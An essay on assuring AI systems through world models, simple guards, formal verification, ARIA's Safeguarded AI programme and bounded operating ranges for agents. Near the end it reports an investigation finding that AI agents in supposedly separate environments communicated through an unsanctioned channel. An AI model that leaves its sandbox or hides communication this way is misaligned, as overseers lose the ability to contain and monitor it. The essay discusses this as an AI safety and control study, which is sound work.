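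Other world models have failed this kind of test. In one setting, several world models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* ranked the control program Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots. Each world model therefore needs to be compared with reality separately, and its users need a stated range of conditions to know when that comparison no longer applies.

### Simple guards for small ranges

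Engineers who specialise in safety-critical systems tend to trust the learned model less than something simpler placed around it. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the position that nobody can strongly assure a large neural network, because its workings are opaque and tests cover only a fraction of the possible cases. They would add a guard, a conventional program that can override the AI. The guard also needs a model of its surroundings, and if it shares the AI's model, it will miss any pedestrian the cameras missed.

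Their solution is to give the guard its own simple model and a very small operating range, which they call a micro-ODD. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little more than a radar and the equations of vehicle motion. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a range such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the guard may brake hard when gentle slowing would be enough, which could cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about dangers outside its range.

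An imperfect world model could make such interventions rarer. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency guard, which detects only an obstruction, would brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system with a more cautious model could change lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove the second system safe, because safety depends on the guard. On the server, the guard could be a fixed rule that keeps a copy of every deleted file, while a world model warns the agent about deletions that people would probably have to reverse.

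The longer report also explains that general-purpose AI is difficult to guard because it could do almost anything anywhere, whereas engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with one function in a known setting. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They also warn that accidents often happen because engineers drew the boundary of a system too narrowly and overlooked the people and institutions around it. When other researchers analysed an AI system for monitoring drug prescriptions with this in mind, they found previously unrecognised hazards. Engineers could likewise overlook the auditor who needs the server logs.

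Researchers at the University of York want world models to represent their own limits. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen from justifying confidence that a system will stay safe. Safety engineers need to know, for example, how much risk a change in visibility causes and whether a car entering fog is still in conditions their evidence covers. Current world models usually leave out such assumptions and limits.

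*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that lists the conditions for safe operation and the causal links between them in a form a computer can check, and illustrates it with examples from driving. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models partly because they allow more rigorous statements about whether a set of safety requirements is complete. However, the requirements can be shown to be complete only for the causes in the model, so engineers still need to know which causes to include.

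### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice, and it has also narrowed its first target. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical cyber-physical settings, where computers control or plan physical processes such as electricity supply. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

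ARIA first changed the programme in November 2025, when it cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so general models would probably soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

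ARIA then dropped its planned second round of cyber-physical projects and let the existing ones finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes one of them, on the supply of medicines. The project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*: AI progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI. It still plans to cover energy, transport and medical devices later, as the tools mature.

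None of these reasons was that world models of physical systems had failed, and ARIA cancelled the second round before it could produce evidence either way. Dalrymple said one practical advantage of starting with software is much faster feedback. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Software also has a precedent in HACMS, a US defence research programme. Its formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

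The thesis mentions weather prediction and epidemiology as possible later applications. For scientific models like these, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. That limit is sensible, because a proof can show that a weather model is consistent with its own assumptions, but checking whether it matches the atmosphere requires observations.

### World models written as code

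For software, developers can often write down the rules that a world model would otherwise have to learn. Li and colleagues describe AutoWebWorld, which represents web environments as a fixed set of states with programmed rules for moving between them. People can inspect such a model, replay it and check it independently of the AI that wrote it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that the world model can even be a running software system. A faithful test copy of a server would be an example.

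A framework called OpenWorld makes such models quick to build. A user lists the variables, possible actions and rules in ordinary language, and a language model writes a program that calculates the next state. OpenWorld accepts the program only if it runs and, in a set of trials, never breaks the conditions the user has declared, such as a ban on negative stock. A second language model can review the program.

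*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on three small simulated worlds, one of which follows a software team's backlog of work and bugs. The programs predicted all 20 steps correctly in all 24 runs, while a language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one error in every run. The programs were also right about states far outside the usual range, where a neural network trained on 10,000 examples got every answer wrong.

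These worlds suited the method well because they followed known rules, and the language model that wrote the programs was given those rules. The test shows that a language model can turn rules into reliable code, which is easier than discovering the rules of a real company. Schwoebel and colleagues say that "verified" means only that a program satisfies the declared conditions. When they used a weaker language model, the checks accepted every program it wrote, but none handled all cases correctly. A stock-control program could likewise keep stock above zero in every trial and still fail to add returned goods.

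### Proofs about software

Ammann notes that the effort of formal verification has historically risen steeply with the size of a system. AI could change that. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, and would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

People can rely on such proofs without trusting the AI that writes them. Kleppmann explains that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Action checks have no equivalent, so if a world model wrongly predicts that a supplier will accept a late payment, no program can detect the error by examining the prediction.

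A proof also covers rare cases that testing would probably miss. For example, a proof could show that a software library never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Passing tests could show only that such crashes are rare on inputs like those tested.

This guarantee covers only inputs up to a set size and specific kinds of error. It does not show that the library does what its users want. Ammann notes that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

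Companies could use verified software to restrict what agents do. Suppose an agent can delete files only through a program that provably cannot delete files on a protected list. If the proof's assumptions hold, the agent could try a million variants of a request without getting a protected file deleted. A learned check offers no such protection against repeated attempts. But the proof doesn't help if someone forgets to list an important file, such as an audit log.

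### How much work fits inside

Every condition that makes a range safer also excludes some work. If 80% of tasks meet each of five independent conditions, only about a third (0.8⁵) meet all five. The excluded tasks may be the most valuable ones, since negotiating with suppliers, answering customers and buying goods all involve people the company does not control. This lends some support to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI rely on well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible.

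Companies can also rearrange work to fit a range. An agent could write and test a new ordering system in a closed copy of the company's computers. People would then review one release instead of thousands of separate actions. The release would still affect customers and suppliers in ways that the closed copy could not show, so people would make fewer judgements about the open environment, but those judgements would be no easier.

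### Whether the boundary holds

A declared range protects people only if the system notices when an action falls outside it. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 9,000 are inside the range and 1,000 outside. The world model misjudges 0.1% of the actions inside and 20% of those outside. A detector refuses 95% of the outside actions and none of the others. The number of misjudged actions that get past the detector is then

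9,000 × 0.001 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.2 = 9 + 10 = 19

More than half of the errors come from 50 out-of-range actions that the detector missed. A perfect model of the range would still leave 10 errors, and raising the detection rate to 99% would leave 11 in total. Developers may therefore gain about as much from a better detector as from a perfect model.

This calculation assumes that the agent does not look for ways out of its environment. An investigation by the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents in supposedly separate environments had communicated through an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

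People can also open a closed environment without meaning to. An administrator might connect the server to a supplier's ordering system, after which a deleted file could stop a delivery. The world model's predictions about the server itself could remain perfect, so its record would not reveal the new risk. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes evidence that a system was safe once from evidence that it stays safe as its deployment changes. For the server, that would mean checking the range again whenever somebody adds a program or a connection, and suspending the agent's permission to delete files until the check is done.
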